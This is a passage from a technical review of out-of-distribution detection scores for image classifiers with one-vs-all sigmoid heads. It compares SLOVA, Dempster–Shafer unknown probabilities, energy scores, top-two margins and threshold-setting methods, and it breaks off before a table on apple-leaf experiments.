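Training already maximises s_y, where y is the true class, because the summed one-vs-all loss is exactly minus the logarithm of s_y. Scoring classes by s_k also leaves the predicted class unchanged, because s_k equals exp(z_k) times the product of all the negative probabilities, and that product is the same for every class.

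Wójcik and colleagues support the score with a theorem about inputs far from the training data. In a network with piecewise-linear ReLU activations, multiplying an input by an ever larger number almost always makes every sigmoid approach either 0 or 1. If each of the K heads is equally likely to approach 0 or 1, independently of the rest, the highest sigmoid approaches 1 unless all K approach 0, which has a probability of 1/2^K. With ten classes, the plain one-vs-all confidence therefore almost certainly approaches 1.

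SLOVA's confidence approaches 1 only if exactly one head's output does. Wójcik and colleagues give the probability of this as 1/2^K too, but any of the K heads could be the one, so it should be K/2^K. For ten classes, that is about 1%, not less than 0.1% as they state. Their conclusion still holds, but it has limited relevance to photographs, because pixel values are bounded and the outputs of trained heads are not independent and equally likely to approach 0 or 1.

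A bigger practical problem is that SLOVA's confidence can fall as the number of classes grows, even when the network classifies the image correctly. Suppose the correct class's head outputs a probability of 1 and each of the 999 other heads outputs 0.001. SLOVA's confidence is then 0.999^999, or about 0.37. If the other heads output 0.01 each, it drops to about 0.00004. Wójcik and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit very large numbers of classes.

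They counter the shrinkage by passing s_k through a fitted curve, a weighted average of powers of s_k, to make confidence match accuracy. They fit the curve on validation images plus a tenth as many images of random noise labelled "none". The curve always rises, so it doesn't change how SLOVA ranks images, and a builder who only needs a threshold can leave it out.

### A probability for "unknown"

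SLOVA's values and the product together cover "cat only", "dog only", "car only" and "none", but they don't have to add up to one. For B, they add up to 0.119. The rest of the probability belongs to patterns such as "cat and dog", which can't occur in a single-label problem.

Cheng and colleagues turn these weights into proper probabilities for K + 1 outcomes, the K known classes and "unknown". They use the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, a set of rules for combining evidence from several sources. Its combination rule multiplies the heads' weights, discards contradictory combinations and rescales what remains.

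1. Head i gives weight p_i to "class i" and weight n_i to "anything except class i", which includes unknown classes.
2. If head i accepts and all the others reject, only class i remains possible. The weight of this pattern is a_i = p_i × Π_{j≠i} n_j, which is SLOVA's s_i.
3. If every head rejects, only "unknown" remains. The weight is a_0 = Π_j n_j, the plain product.
4. If two or more heads accept, their answers contradict each other, and the rule discards the pattern.
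5. Dividing a_i by a_0 cancels every factor except head i's own, which leaves p_i/n_i. Since p_i = exp(z_i)/(1 + exp(z_i)) and n_i = 1/(1 + exp(z_i)), the ratio is exp(z_i).
6. The remaining weights therefore add up to a_0 + Σ_i a_i = a_0 × (1 + Σ_j exp(z_j)).
7. Dividing each weight by this total gives the probabilities:

p_unknown = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(z_j))

q_i = exp(z_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(z_j))

The q_i also appear in Cheng and colleagues' hybrid training loss. For B, the weights are 0.0721 for cat, 0.0437 for dog, 0.00001 for car and 0.0036 for unknown. Dividing them by their total of 0.119 gives 0.604, 0.366, 0.0001 and 0.030.

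Rescaling hides how much the heads disagreed. The rule discards 88% of the original weight as contradictory for B, compared with under 1% for A. SLOVA does not rescale, so its confidence for B is much lower than the 0.604 here.

Cheng and colleagues use the K + 1 probabilities to tell unknown images from ambiguous ones. They label an image unknown if p_unknown is at least as large as every q_i. Otherwise, they accept the class with the largest q_i if that value is above a chosen limit, and leave the image unclassified as ambiguous if it isn't. With a limit of 0.7, this rule accepts A as a cat, sets B aside as ambiguous and rejects C as unknown.

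The rule's test for "unknown" is equivalent to a plain threshold of 0.5 on the heads. Since p_unknown is at least as large as q_i exactly when exp(z_i) is at most 1, the rule classifies an image as unknown when no logit is above zero, which means every negative probability is at least 0.5.

### The same ranking as the energy score

The only part of p_unknown that depends on the image is the sum of the exponentials, whose logarithm is the energy score E. So

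p_unknown = 1 / (1 + exp(E))

Whenever E goes up, p_unknown goes down, so the two scores rank any set of images in the same order and have identical AUROC and FPR95 on the same network. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score for ordinary softmax classifiers, with an adjustable temperature that is 1 here.

If a one-vs-all network with p_unknown beats a softmax network with MSP, the improvement could come from the score, the training, or both. Using the energy score on the softmax network is a fairer control. The formula is then the same for both networks, so any remaining advantage must come from training.

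Training could make a difference, because the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax loss does not constrain. For a softmax network, p_unknown is only a relabelled energy score, and a value of 0.03 is not a 3% probability.

Liu and colleagues also show that MSP loses useful information, because its logarithm is the highest logit minus the energy score, and both tend to be higher for familiar images. In one of their examples, the MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an unknown photograph of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

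Pei, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Free Lunch for Generating Effective Outlier Supervision*, reach the same K + 1 probabilities and split them into two factors:

q_i = softmax_i × (1 − p_unknown)

The first factor is the probability of class i if the image belongs to a known class, and the second is the probability that it does. For the cat class, this gives 0.622 × 0.970 = 0.604 for B and 0.987 × 0.018 = 0.018 for C. An ordinary classifier provides only the first factor. Pei and colleagues train a separate output for the second.

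*NegAS* (2026), which detects unknown objects with image-text models, argues that energy formulas built for softmax are "not directly compatible" with sigmoid outputs. This objection is fair if an object can have several labels, because the derivation above discards those cases. But if the classes are mutually exclusive, the derivation starts from sigmoids and arrives at the energy score.

One complication is that Cheng and colleagues' published AUROC figures do not use p_unknown by itself. They want a single score that is low for unknown images and also for likely misclassifications, so they take

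min(1 − p_unknown, max q_i + ε)

where ε is a small adjustment. Without ε the second term would always be the smaller or equal one, because the q_i add up to 1 − p_unknown. With ε at 0.1, for illustration, the score is 0.98 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.02 for C.

The combined score did only slightly better than the highest sigmoid. On the same WideResNet, trained with the hybrid loss, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10 and the highest sigmoid had 0.938. On CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 0.805 and 0.799.

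### How the scores treat the three images

| Score | A: clear cat | B: cat or dog | C: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative probabilities (cat, dog, car) | 0.018, 0.993, 0.998 | 0.047, 0.076, 0.998 | 0.982, 0.9999, 0.9999 |
| Lowest negative probability (high = unknown) | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.982 |
| Product of all n_k (high = unknown) | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.982 |
| p_unknown (high = unknown) | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.982 |
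| Energy score (high = known) | 4.00 | 3.47 | −3.99 |
| SLOVA confidence (high = known) | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Largest q_i (high = known) | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| MSP (high = known) | 0.9998 | 0.62 | 0.987 |

All the one-vs-all scores separate A from C. B, the cat-or-dog picture, scores as known under the lowest negative probability, the product, p_unknown and the energy score, as very doubtful under SLOVA, and in between under the largest q_i. MSP gets the order wrong, since it would flag B long before the unknown picture.

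SLOVA can make the same kind of error when two heads both output probabilities near 1. If the cat and dog logits were both 6, its confidence would be about 0.002, lower than for C.

Whether B should be flagged depends on what happens to flagged images. If B is only a blurred cat, flagging it as unknown is an error. But if a person reviews every flagged image, B may be worth flagging, since the system cannot name it reliably. A fox might also produce the same logits. The margin between the two lowest negative probabilities measures this ambiguity, and it is 0.03 for B and 0.98 for A.

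For single-label images, the energy score or the lowest negative probability is a sensible default. Another advantage of both is that their rankings of images don't change when the same constant is added to every logit of every image, which is roughly the effect of weighting positives more heavily during training. This shift can change the rankings from the product and SLOVA, because they depend on where zero lies on the logit scale. SLOVA makes more sense when there are few classes and ambiguous images should be flagged too, and the product makes more sense when images can have several labels.

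### When the heads are not independent

Both the product and SLOVA multiply probabilities from different heads, which is valid only if the heads' answers are independent given the image. This assumption is mostly a convenience. K heads have 2^K possible patterns of yes and no, and K separate probabilities do not determine how likely each pattern is. Assuming independence makes it possible to calculate the probability of each pattern without any further training.

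For single-label images it cannot be strictly true, because a picture of a cat is thereby not a picture of a dog. If the head probabilities are accurate and the classes exclude one another, the probability that none applies is

1 − (p_1 + … + p_K)

This formula correctly gives zero for the earlier picture that is 40% likely to be a cat, 35% a dog and 25% a car. The product is 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.75, or about 0.29, and p_unknown is 0.39. Cheng and colleagues' rule would classify the picture as unknown.

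Whatever the dependence between the classes, the probability that no class applies is at most the lowest negative probability and at least 1 − Σ p_k. The product and p_unknown always lie between these limits. For A and C the limits are less than 0.01 apart, so assumptions about dependence hardly matter. For B the lower limit is −0.88, which places no constraint because a probability cannot be negative. A limit this low also shows that the cat and dog heads cannot both be right.

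In *RbA* ("rejected by all"), Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) label each pixel of a street scene and assume that classes exclude one another. Their score for "unknown" is minus the sum of the pixel's class scores. They found that pixels on the border between two known regions, such as road and pavement, often get moderate scores for both classes. A score based only on the best class may flag these pixels as unknown. Adding the two scores marks them as familiar, which reduces false alarms along these borders.

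On images from the known classes, accurate probabilities add up to one, so 1 − Σ p_k is zero. Learning those classes perfectly is therefore not enough to make the score detect unknown images. Detection depends on how the heads extrapolate beyond their training data.

A shared backbone causes a different kind of dependence, because heads that use the same features tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an unusual texture raises the positive probability of each of 100 heads to 0.1. The lowest negative probability is 0.9, but the product of all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, and p_unknown is 0.08. The product and p_unknown are so low because they count one texture as 100 separate pieces of evidence that the image is familiar.

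When an image has several labels, they can also depend on one another, as "fork" and "knife" do. Wang and colleagues say that their derivation assumes independence only to make the interpretation easier, and that their experimental results do not rely on it. *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024) credits later work by Zhang and Taneva-Popova with showing that joint energy is the optimal probabilistic score for multi-label images, but notes that the approach assumes independent labels. Experiments can show that a score ranks images well even though the assumption is false, but that does not make the product a trustworthy probability.

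### Setting the threshold

Since none of these scores is reliable as a literal probability, the threshold should come from data. The usual method needs only familiar images.

1. Set aside in-distribution images that played no part in training.
2. Compute the chosen score for each of them.
3. Sort the scores from most to least familiar.
4. Place the threshold so that 95% of the images fall on the familiar side.

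With 2,000 held-out images and the lowest negative probability as the score, the threshold is the 1,900th lowest score. Training images are a poor substitute for held-out ones because the network usually fits them more closely than new images. The threshold would then be too strict, and the detector would flag more than 5% of new familiar images.

Liu et al. and Wang et al. both choose thresholds from in-distribution data in this way. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes the same quantile rule as a form of conformal risk control, a family of methods that use held-out data to limit error rates. According to the paper, the rule keeps the share of familiar images wrongly flagged approximately at the chosen level on future data. This depends on the future images being like the held-out ones. The rule does not guarantee how many unknown images the detector will catch.

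The sample size also matters, because chance typically moves the true acceptance rate by about half a percentage point with 2,000 held-out images and by about two points with 100.

If an image must pass several scores, each with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the false-alarm rate rises above 5%. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) includes a filter that accepts an input only if three detectors all accept it, and notes that the guarantee holds for each detector separately but not for all three together. With 95% thresholds, the filter would reject about 14% of familiar inputs if the detectors' errors are independent, and 15% in the worst case. The false-alarm rate would also rise in a system that rejects an image when either its energy score or its SLOVA confidence fails its threshold. To control the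 overall rate, the thresholds should be set by how often the complete rule accepts held-out familiar images.

### One threshold or one per class

An overall acceptance rate of 95% can hide large differences between classes. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measured these differences on softmax networks, using the highest logit as the score. With a single threshold, the acceptance rate across predicted classes ranged from 91.2% to 97.5% on CIFAR-10, from 75.9% to 100% for a network that classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign, and from 72.9% to 100% on ImageNet.

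When false-alarm rates differ between classes, the overall rate depends on the mix of classes. Suppose a detector accepts 99% of cats and 91% of dogs. On a held-out set with equal numbers of each, it accepts 95% of images. If 90% of the images in deployment are dogs and the rest are cats, acceptance falls to 91.8% and false alarms rise from 5% to 8.2%, even though the rate for each class is the same.

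Guarrera and colleagues solve this by sorting the held-out images by predicted class and setting a 95% threshold within each group. A new image must pass the threshold for its predicted class. This brought acceptance rates to between 94.9% and 95.0% for every CIFAR-10 class, and to between 90.0% and 94.9% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figures are probably too good, because with about 1,000 images per class, chance alone would spread the rates more widely on fresh data. This suggests that the same images were used to set and check the thresholds.

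Evenness can cause the detector to miss more unknown images. The table gives the average share of unknown images that it wrongly accepted, again with the highest logit as the score.

| Network | One threshold | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 39% | 42% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 73% | 71% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 33% | 35% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 57% | 65% |

Guarrera and colleagues call the trade-off slight and well worth it. That is reasonable for the first three networks, but on ImageNet, per-class thresholds let through another 8% of the unknown images.

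Guarrera and colleagues point out that rare classes are a further difficulty. If a class has only 20 held-out images, its 95% threshold depends on the one or two most unusual images. A builder can keep a shared threshold for such classes and set separate thresholds only for classes with a few hundred images.

Shu and colleagues set per-class thresholds in DOC, their text classifier, without held-out data. They take the head's probabilities for the training documents of its own class and treat them as one half of a bell curve centred on 1. To complete the curve, they add a mirror image of each value above 1, so that 0.9 gains a partner at 1.1. They then compute the standard deviation σ_k and set the threshold at

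t_k = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ_k)

Because the centre is fixed at 1, σ_k is the root mean square of the class's negative probabilities. If σ_k is 0.05, the head accepts a document only if its output is at least 0.85. If σ_k is about 0.17 or higher, the threshold is 0.5.

The fitted thresholds helped most when many classes were unknown. With 5 of 20 newsgroup topics known, replacing a threshold of 0.5 with the fitted thresholds raised the macro-F1 score from 75.9 to 82.3. On product reviews with a quarter of the classes known, the score rose from 51.1 to 61.2. With three quarters of the newsgroup topics known, the score fell from 87.4 to 86.2 because the stricter thresholds rejected more documents from known topics.

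The bell curve is a rough approximation because sigmoid outputs often crowd close to 1, with a long tail below. A cutoff at three standard deviations may therefore exclude a different share of cases from the 0.3% expected under a true bell curve. That share can be as high as one in nine, even on the training data. The method also has the problem that training images fit too well. Quantiles from held-out images are a better choice when there are enough images, with Shu and colleagues' fit as a fallback.

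DOC's decision rule also has a flaw when classes have different thresholds, because the most probable class may fail its threshold while another class passes. Suppose cat has a probability of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.90, while dog has a probability of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.70. The rule keeps the image because dog passes, but labels it a cat because cat has the higher probability. Choosing only among the classes that pass would label the image a dog, and Guarrera and colleagues' rule would reject it.

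## The margin between the negative probabilities of competing labels

The scores compared so far mostly measure how well any label fits an image, whereas the negative-probability margin measures how far the best-fitting label is ahead of the next best. The margin can distinguish a clear picture of a cat from one that could show a cat or a dog, but on its own it can't distinguish the ambiguous picture from one that shows neither.

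### What the margin measures

Let n_(1) be the lowest negative probability for an image and n_(2) the second-lowest. The margin is

m = n_(2) − n_(1)

The label with the lowest negative probability is also the one with the highest sigmoid output. If p_(1) and p_(2) are the two highest outputs, then

m = (1 − p_(2)) − (1 − p_(1)) = p_(1) − p_(2)

The margin equals the gap between the two highest sigmoids. For image A, the clear cat with logits of 4, −5 and −6, subtracting the cat label's negative probability from the runner-up's gives 0.993 − 0.018 = 0.975.

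A large margin means that one head accepts the image and all the others reject it. If m is 0.9, for example, the lowest negative probability is at most 0.1 and the second-lowest is at least 0.9. A small margin is harder to interpret because it only means that the two leading heads gave similar outputs, which could both be high or both low.

Rewriting the margin as a product shows the different ways it can shrink:

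m = p_(1) × n_(2) × (1 − exp(−(z_(1) − z_(2))))

The margin p_(1) − p_(2) equals p_(1)n_(2) − p_(2)n_(1). The second product is the first times exp(−(z_(1) − z_(2))), so the margin equals p_(1)n_(2)(1 − exp(−(z_(1) − z_(2)))). The factor p_(1) is small when no head accepts the image, and n_(2) is small when the top two heads both accept it. The last factor is above 0.95 once the top two logits differ by more than 3.

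With two classes, p_(1) × n_(2) equals SLOVA's confidence. With more classes, SLOVA's confidence also depends on the remaining heads, whereas the margin depends only on the top two.

### Logits or probabilities

The gap can also be measured in logits, as z_(1) − z_(2). This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two highest softmax probabilities, because the softmax denominators cancel. The table gives four pairs of cat and dog logits with the same gap of 5, so softmax gives each pair odds of 148 to 1 in favour of cat.

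| Cat and dog logits | Logit margin | Negative probabilities | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −9 | 5 | 0.982, 0.9999 | 0.018 |
| 2.5, −2.5 | 5 | 0.076, 0.924 | 0.848 |
| 4, −1 | 5 | 0.018, 0.731 | 0.713 |
| 9, 4 | 5 | 0.0001, 0.018 | 0.018 |

The first row shows the two highest logits for image C, the unknown picture. The margin between them suggests a confident prediction, although every head rejects the image. A detector using the probability margin of 0.018 would flag it.

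Like softmax, the logit margin loses the level that all the logits share. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no comparison of logits whose weights add up to zero can recover this level, including the top logit minus the average of the rest.

Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, the probability margin depends on the level of the two logits as well as the difference between them. This makes it sensitive to how the developer weighted positives in training. For example, a positive weight of 999 turns logits of −4 and −9 into 2.9 and −2.1, which raises the probability margin from 0.018 to 0.84 but leaves the logit margin at 5.

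### Ambiguity and novelty

The probability margin is 0.028 for image B, the cat-or-dog picture, and 0.018 for image C. Any sensible threshold on the margin flags both. Even a small increase in B's dog logit, from 2.5 to 2.8, would reduce its margin to 0.010 and make B rank as more suspicious than C. The lowest negative probability is 0.047 for B and 0.982 for C, so it separates them easily.

Cheng and colleagues recount that older work on pattern recognition distinguished distance rejection, which meant rejecting inputs from outside the known classes, from ambiguity rejection, which meant declining to choose between known classes when the choice was unclear. Chow proved that thresholding the highest class probability is optimal for ambiguity rejection, provided the probabilities are correct. Real classifiers only approximate these probabilities, so researchers also used substitutes, including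 the difference between the top two logits.

An early neural example is the network LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. It read digits from US postal codes and reached a 1% error rate by rejecting about 9% of the digits. The network had one output unit per digit, and they trained the correct unit towards +1 and the others towards −1, much like one-vs-all heads. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, trace the top-two rule for neural networks to this system. The inputs were isolated digits, so the rule mainly had to deal with ambiguity.

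A score can be good at detecting novelty but bad at detecting ambiguity. Cheng and colleagues trained a softmax ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet classes and compared MSP with the energy score. The energy score was better at detecting unknown images, with an AUROC of 0.880 against 0.834 for MSP, but worse at finding the network's mistakes on familiar images. Its average error over growing shares of the images was 8.4%, against 5.0% for MSP.

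Jiang and colleagues found a similar conflict outside image recognition. They distinguish "correctness", meaning that the top candidate is right, from "presence", meaning that the list contains a right answer. For patients with very rare diseases, they used Exomiser, a program that ranks candidate genes from a patient's symptoms. Its top answer was right in 13.3% of all cases and in 29.0% of the tenth of cases with the largest margins between the top two scores. The top score alone did not help identify reliable cases.

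The presence test used a system that retrieves scientific abstracts relevant to a claim. When the relevant abstracts were removed for some claims, the logit margin was the worst of three signals for detecting that no good answer remained. Detecting an unknown image is also a presence problem, so this result is a reason not to rely on the margin alone.

### A rule that uses both numbers

A detector can combine the lowest negative probability with the margin.

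1. If the lowest negative probability is above a novelty threshold, flag the image as unknown.
2. Otherwise, if the margin is below an ambiguity threshold, flag the image as ambiguous and report the two leading labels.
3. Otherwise, accept the leading label.

With both thresholds at 0.5, the rule accepts A as a cat, reports B as "cat or dog" and flags C as unknown. Cheng and colleagues' rule also checks for novelty first, but it detects ambiguity from the largest of the K + 1 probabilities. Unlike that probability, the margin identifies the competing label, which helps a person reviewing the image.

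The novelty threshold matters less when the margin is in probabilities. The margin m cannot exceed 1 − n_(1), so an image with a margin of at least 0.5 always has a lowest negative probability of at most 0.5. In this example, the margin alone determines which images the system accepts, and the lowest negative probability is used only to sort the flagged images by likely cause. If the margin is in logits, the novelty check is essential, because C would easily pass the ambiguity check.

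A novelty threshold of 0.5 can also mislabel ambiguous images as unknown, even when the heads are accurate. A picture that is 40% likely to be a cat, 35% a dog and 25% a car has a lowest negative probability of 0.6, so the rule labels it unknown. With a novelty threshold of 0.9, the picture would reach the second step and count as ambiguous, with a margin of 0.05. The system would withhold an answer either way, but the higher threshold would give the reviewer a more accurate reason.

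The ambiguous group will still contain some unknown images. A fox that both the cat and dog heads accept has a low negative probability and a small margin, like B, so the reviewer needs "neither" as an option. The margin also helps with novelty here, since a detector that used only the lowest negative probability would accept the fox.

Sorting flagged images by cause may be harder on real data than in these examples. Padhy and colleagues used distance-based one-vs-all logits and found a large overlap between unknown images and misclassified familiar ones, especially at low confidence. Considering the runner-up label alongside their confidence score might separate some of the overlapping images, but a misclassified familiar image that every head rejects would still look unknown.

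### When both heads saturate

In the last row of the table, with logits of 9 and 4, both heads give outputs close to 1 that differ by only 0.018. The cat logit is clearly higher, but the sigmoid compresses the difference. By symmetry, the margin is the same as in the first row, where both heads reject the image. In 32-bit arithmetic, logits of 30 and 20 both give a sigmoid of exactly 1, so rounding reduces the margin to zero.

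One remedy is to use the lowest negative probability for novelty and the logit margin for ambiguity, since the logit margin doesn't saturate. Another is to compare the logarithms of the negative probabilities:

log n_(2) − log n_(1) = log(1 + exp(z_(1))) − log(1 + exp(z_(2)))

This gap is 4.98 for logits of 9 and 4, close to the logit margin of 5. It is 4.01 for image A, 0.47 for B and 0.018 for C, where it equals the probability margin to three decimals. In these calculations, the gap preserves one head's clear lead over another when both accept an image, and it still flags an image that every head rejects. It needs testing on real images before anyone relies on it.

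When two heads both output probabilities near 1, even a clear margin between them may not be reliable. If each image has only one correct label, at least one of the two heads is badly wrong, and it could be the one with the higher output. This can be tested by measuring how often the higher-scoring label is correct on held-out images where both heads output more than 0.9.

### Similar classes and long class lists

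Near-duplicate classes make the margin small even for familiar images. Suppose a classifier has separate heads for huskies and malamutes, two similar breeds of sled dog. A photograph of a husky might get outputs of 0.95 and 0.90, for a margin of 0.05. If the exact breed matters, it is reasonable to flag the photograph. If it doesn't, the builder can group the breeds and compare the highest output inside the group with the highest outside it. If the highest output outside the group is 0.02, the margin becomes 0.93.

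The opposite error occurs when an unknown class resembles only one known class. Impiö and Raitoharju (2024), in *Improving Taxonomic Image-based Out-of-distribution Detection With DNA Barcodes*, trained softmax networks on images of insects and other small animals, leaving out one group each time. When they left out *Polycentropus irroratus*, the network assigned 95% of its images to *Polycentropus flavomaculatus*, a species in the same genus. If only one head of a one-vs-all classifier accepts such an animal, the margin is large and the detector treats the animal as known. A second lookalike among the known classes could split the response and reduce the margin. The margin for an unknown image therefore depends partly on how finely the class list divides similar things.

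With a longer class list, more labels also compete with the leading one. Suppose each wrong head has a 0.1% chance of accepting a familiar image, independently of the others. At least one wrong head then accepts the image 0.9% of the time with 10 classes and 63% of the time with 1,000. Real heads make correlated errors, so the true figures will differ, but a margin threshold chosen for 10 classes is unlikely to suit 1,000.

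Many small errors do much less harm to the margin. If the correct head outputs 1 and the 999 others output 0.01 each, the margin is still 0.99, although SLOVA's confidence falls almost to zero. Hard-negative training might reduce the larger errors, since it updates the heads for the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, the two that the margin compares when an image is classified correctly.

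### Experiments on top-two margins

No published experiment seems to have tested the gap between the two highest one-vs-all probabilities as an OOD score, whether under the name "top-two margin", "one-vs-all margin" or "negative-class margin". *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a different margin, the difference during training between the top score of a known image and that of an outlier image. It therefore compares two images rather than two labels for one image.

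The most closely related tests use softmax networks. Impiö and Raitoharju trained 39 networks, each on 38 groups of animals with the remaining group as the unknown class. One of their scores was the second-highest probability divided by the highest. They call these probabilities "sigmoid" in places, but their formula is softmax. The ratio therefore equals exp(−(z_(1) − z_(2))) and ranks images in the same order as the logit margin. Its average AUROC was 0.798, compared with 0.804 for MSP and 0.800 for the energy score. These differences are much smaller than the variation between the 39 networks, so the logit margin was about as good as the standard scores here.

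They also tried dividing the second-highest logit by the highest, but this did worse, with an AUROC of 0.762. Adding the same constant to every logit changes this ratio, and softmax training does not determine that constant.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a broader gap called LogitGap, which is the highest logit minus the average of the next N − 1 logits. Setting N = 2 gives the top-two margin. They tested different values of N with 100 ImageNet classes on CLIP, a network that scores images against text labels. Detection was worst when N was very small or very large, and fairly stable when N was between 20% and 50% of the number of classes. They argue that too few logits leave out useful information and too many add noise from irrelevant classes. This suggests that when there are many classes, the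 second-highest logit alone is a poor summary of the competing labels.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with LogitGap had an average AUROC of 0.906 and an FPR95 of 34.9%, compared with 0.898 and 37.2% for MSP. LogitGap's default value of N is 20% of the classes. If this experiment used the default, N was 2 and the score was exactly the difference between the two largest logits.

The logits from a CIFAR-10 network help explain how a gap between logits can detect novel images even though it discards their shared level. The highest logit averaged 9.02 on familiar images and 5.54 on pictures of textures, while the average of the other logits rose from −0.12 to 0.85. Both changes narrowed the gap. If all the logits had fallen by the same amount, the gap would not have changed, so it could not have detected the textures. Builders of one-vs-all networks can compute the same averages to check which pattern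 their own logits follow.

Liang, Peng and Sun report the most favourable result for the logit margin, but on a different task. They mixed 50,000 ImageNet pictures of familiar classes with 17,256 pictures of unknown classes and counted every accepted picture of an unknown class as an error. The table gives the error rate for EVA, a large and accurate image classifier, averaged as they accepted more pictures, starting with the most confident and stopping at either a tenth of the set or all of it.

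| Score | Familiar only, top tenth | With unknowns, top tenth | With unknowns, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.2% | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| MSP | 3.2% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
| Highest logit | 5.5% | 21.1% | 14.9% |
| Energy score | 8.1% | 27.3% | 18.1% |

The logit margin kept unknown images out of the most confident tenth far better than MSP did, but its advantage over the whole set was small. These figures can't replace an AUROC for unknown images, because the measure doesn't separate novelty from ordinary mistakes and the energy score did poorly even on familiar images. Training also doesn't fix the shared level of the logits in a softmax network, so the margin may lose less by discarding that level than it would in a one-vs-all network.

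Liang, Peng and Sun also prove that the ranking of images by MSP approaches the ranking by the logit margin, z_(1) − z_(2), as you multiply all the logits by an ever larger number. Unlike MSP, the logit margin ranks images in the same order whatever positive number you multiply the logits by. Rescaling can change the ranking by the probability margin, because it changes how strongly the sigmoids saturate.

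A builder can't choose the better score from outputs on unlabelled images alone. Jiang and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical cases that have identical scores. In both, the top score and the margin vary independently, and the leading answer is right half the time. It is right exactly when the margin is above its midpoint in the first case, and exactly when the top score is above its midpoint in the second. If the system accepts the half of inputs with the largest margins, the accepted answers are 100% accurate in the first case and 50% accurate in the second. Using the top score reverses these results. Choosing between the margin and the lowest negative probability therefore requires labelled images, including some from classes outside the training set.

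## How the scores have compared with softmax baselines

In published tests, networks with one-vs-all heads have usually detected unknown images better than softmax networks scored by maximum softmax probability. The advantage is less reliable when the softmax network uses a better score, such as energy. Some of the largest gains come from experiments where the softmax baseline did unusually badly, and few comparisons report repeated training runs.

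### What a fair comparison needs

A one-vs-all detector usually differs from the MSP baseline in both the loss used to train the network and the score computed from its logits. Separating the two effects requires testing each loss with each score. The MSP, highest logit, energy score and highest sigmoid can all be computed from any network's logits. The highest sigmoid ranks images in the same order as the highest logit, so the four scores give three different rankings per network, or six results for the two losses. None of the experiments below includes all six.

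Both networks also need the same backbone, training images and amount of tuning. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, followed a careful procedure, although they did not test sigmoid heads. They chose each network's settings by its accuracy on familiar validation images. When they had two candidate scores, they chose between them on a validation set of unknown images. They kept other unknown images, both near and far, for the final test.

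They also trained every network five times. The standard deviation of the AUROC across runs ranged from 0.001 to 0.014, depending on the loss and the test set. If the standard deviation is 0.014 for a single run, it is about 0.02 for the difference between two runs, so a gain of 0.02 from one run of each method could easily be chance.

The unknown images usually come from a different collection than the familiar ones. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that a detector can exploit differences between the collections. For example, a detector that responds to resolution or lighting may appear to detect unfamiliar objects.

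### Known classes in the unknown set

Some test sets of unknown images contain known classes by mistake, so a detector that correctly accepts one of those images is counted as wrong. Rozumnyi and colleagues recount that the NINCO team, whose OOD test set for ImageNet dates from 2023, inspected the existing sets and found some pictures of ImageNet classes in each.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate if the stray pictures score like other familiar images. Let c be their share of the test set, A the detector's true AUROC and F its true FPR95. The measured values are then

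AUROC = (1 − c) × A + 0.5 × c

FPR95 = (1 − c) × F + 0.95 × c

With c at 10%, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR95 of 9.5%, and the AUROC gap between any two detectors shrinks by a tenth. Their order stays the same under this assumption. It can change if the stray pictures are hard to recognise, because a weak classifier may score higher by flagging pictures it fails to recognise.

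The opposite mistake also occurs, since some of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that serve as the familiar set in most large tests show no ImageNet class. A recent relabelling effort, ReImageNet, left 2,597 of them without a class, and Rozumnyi and colleagues checked each one. Two annotators judged every image separately, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar ImageNet classes. A third joined them to settle disagreements.

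They concluded that 655 images were truly unknown, 962 did show an ImageNet class and 980 were too ambiguous to use. One of the 655 is labelled "electric ray" but shows a Denison barb, a different fish. Even among the 474 images that the relabellers had marked as showing no ImageNet class, only 205 turned out to be unknown, so near-OOD images can evidently be hard for people to label correctly.

The 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set, but they matter at the FPR95 threshold, where a detector can reject 5% of the supposedly familiar images, or 2,500. If a detector correctly flagged all 655, they would make up about a quarter of those rejections.

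Rozumnyi and colleagues turned the 655 images into a separate test set, which is very hard. They tested eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 scores, including MSP, the highest logit and energy. The best combination accepted 64.4% of the unknown images at the FPR95 threshold, and a ResNet-50 with its best score accepted 80.2%. They did not compare one-vs-all training with softmax training, so it is unknown whether separate heads would do better on these images.

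### Independent heads on apple leaves

The largest gains for one-vs-all heads trained without outlier data come from Shah's experiment on apple leaves. Shah fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on 8,527 leaf photographs, once with a softmax output and once with five independent heads. With the heads, an image's score was its lowest negative probability. The table gives these results alongside those of four methods that used outlier data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the five per-class accuracies.

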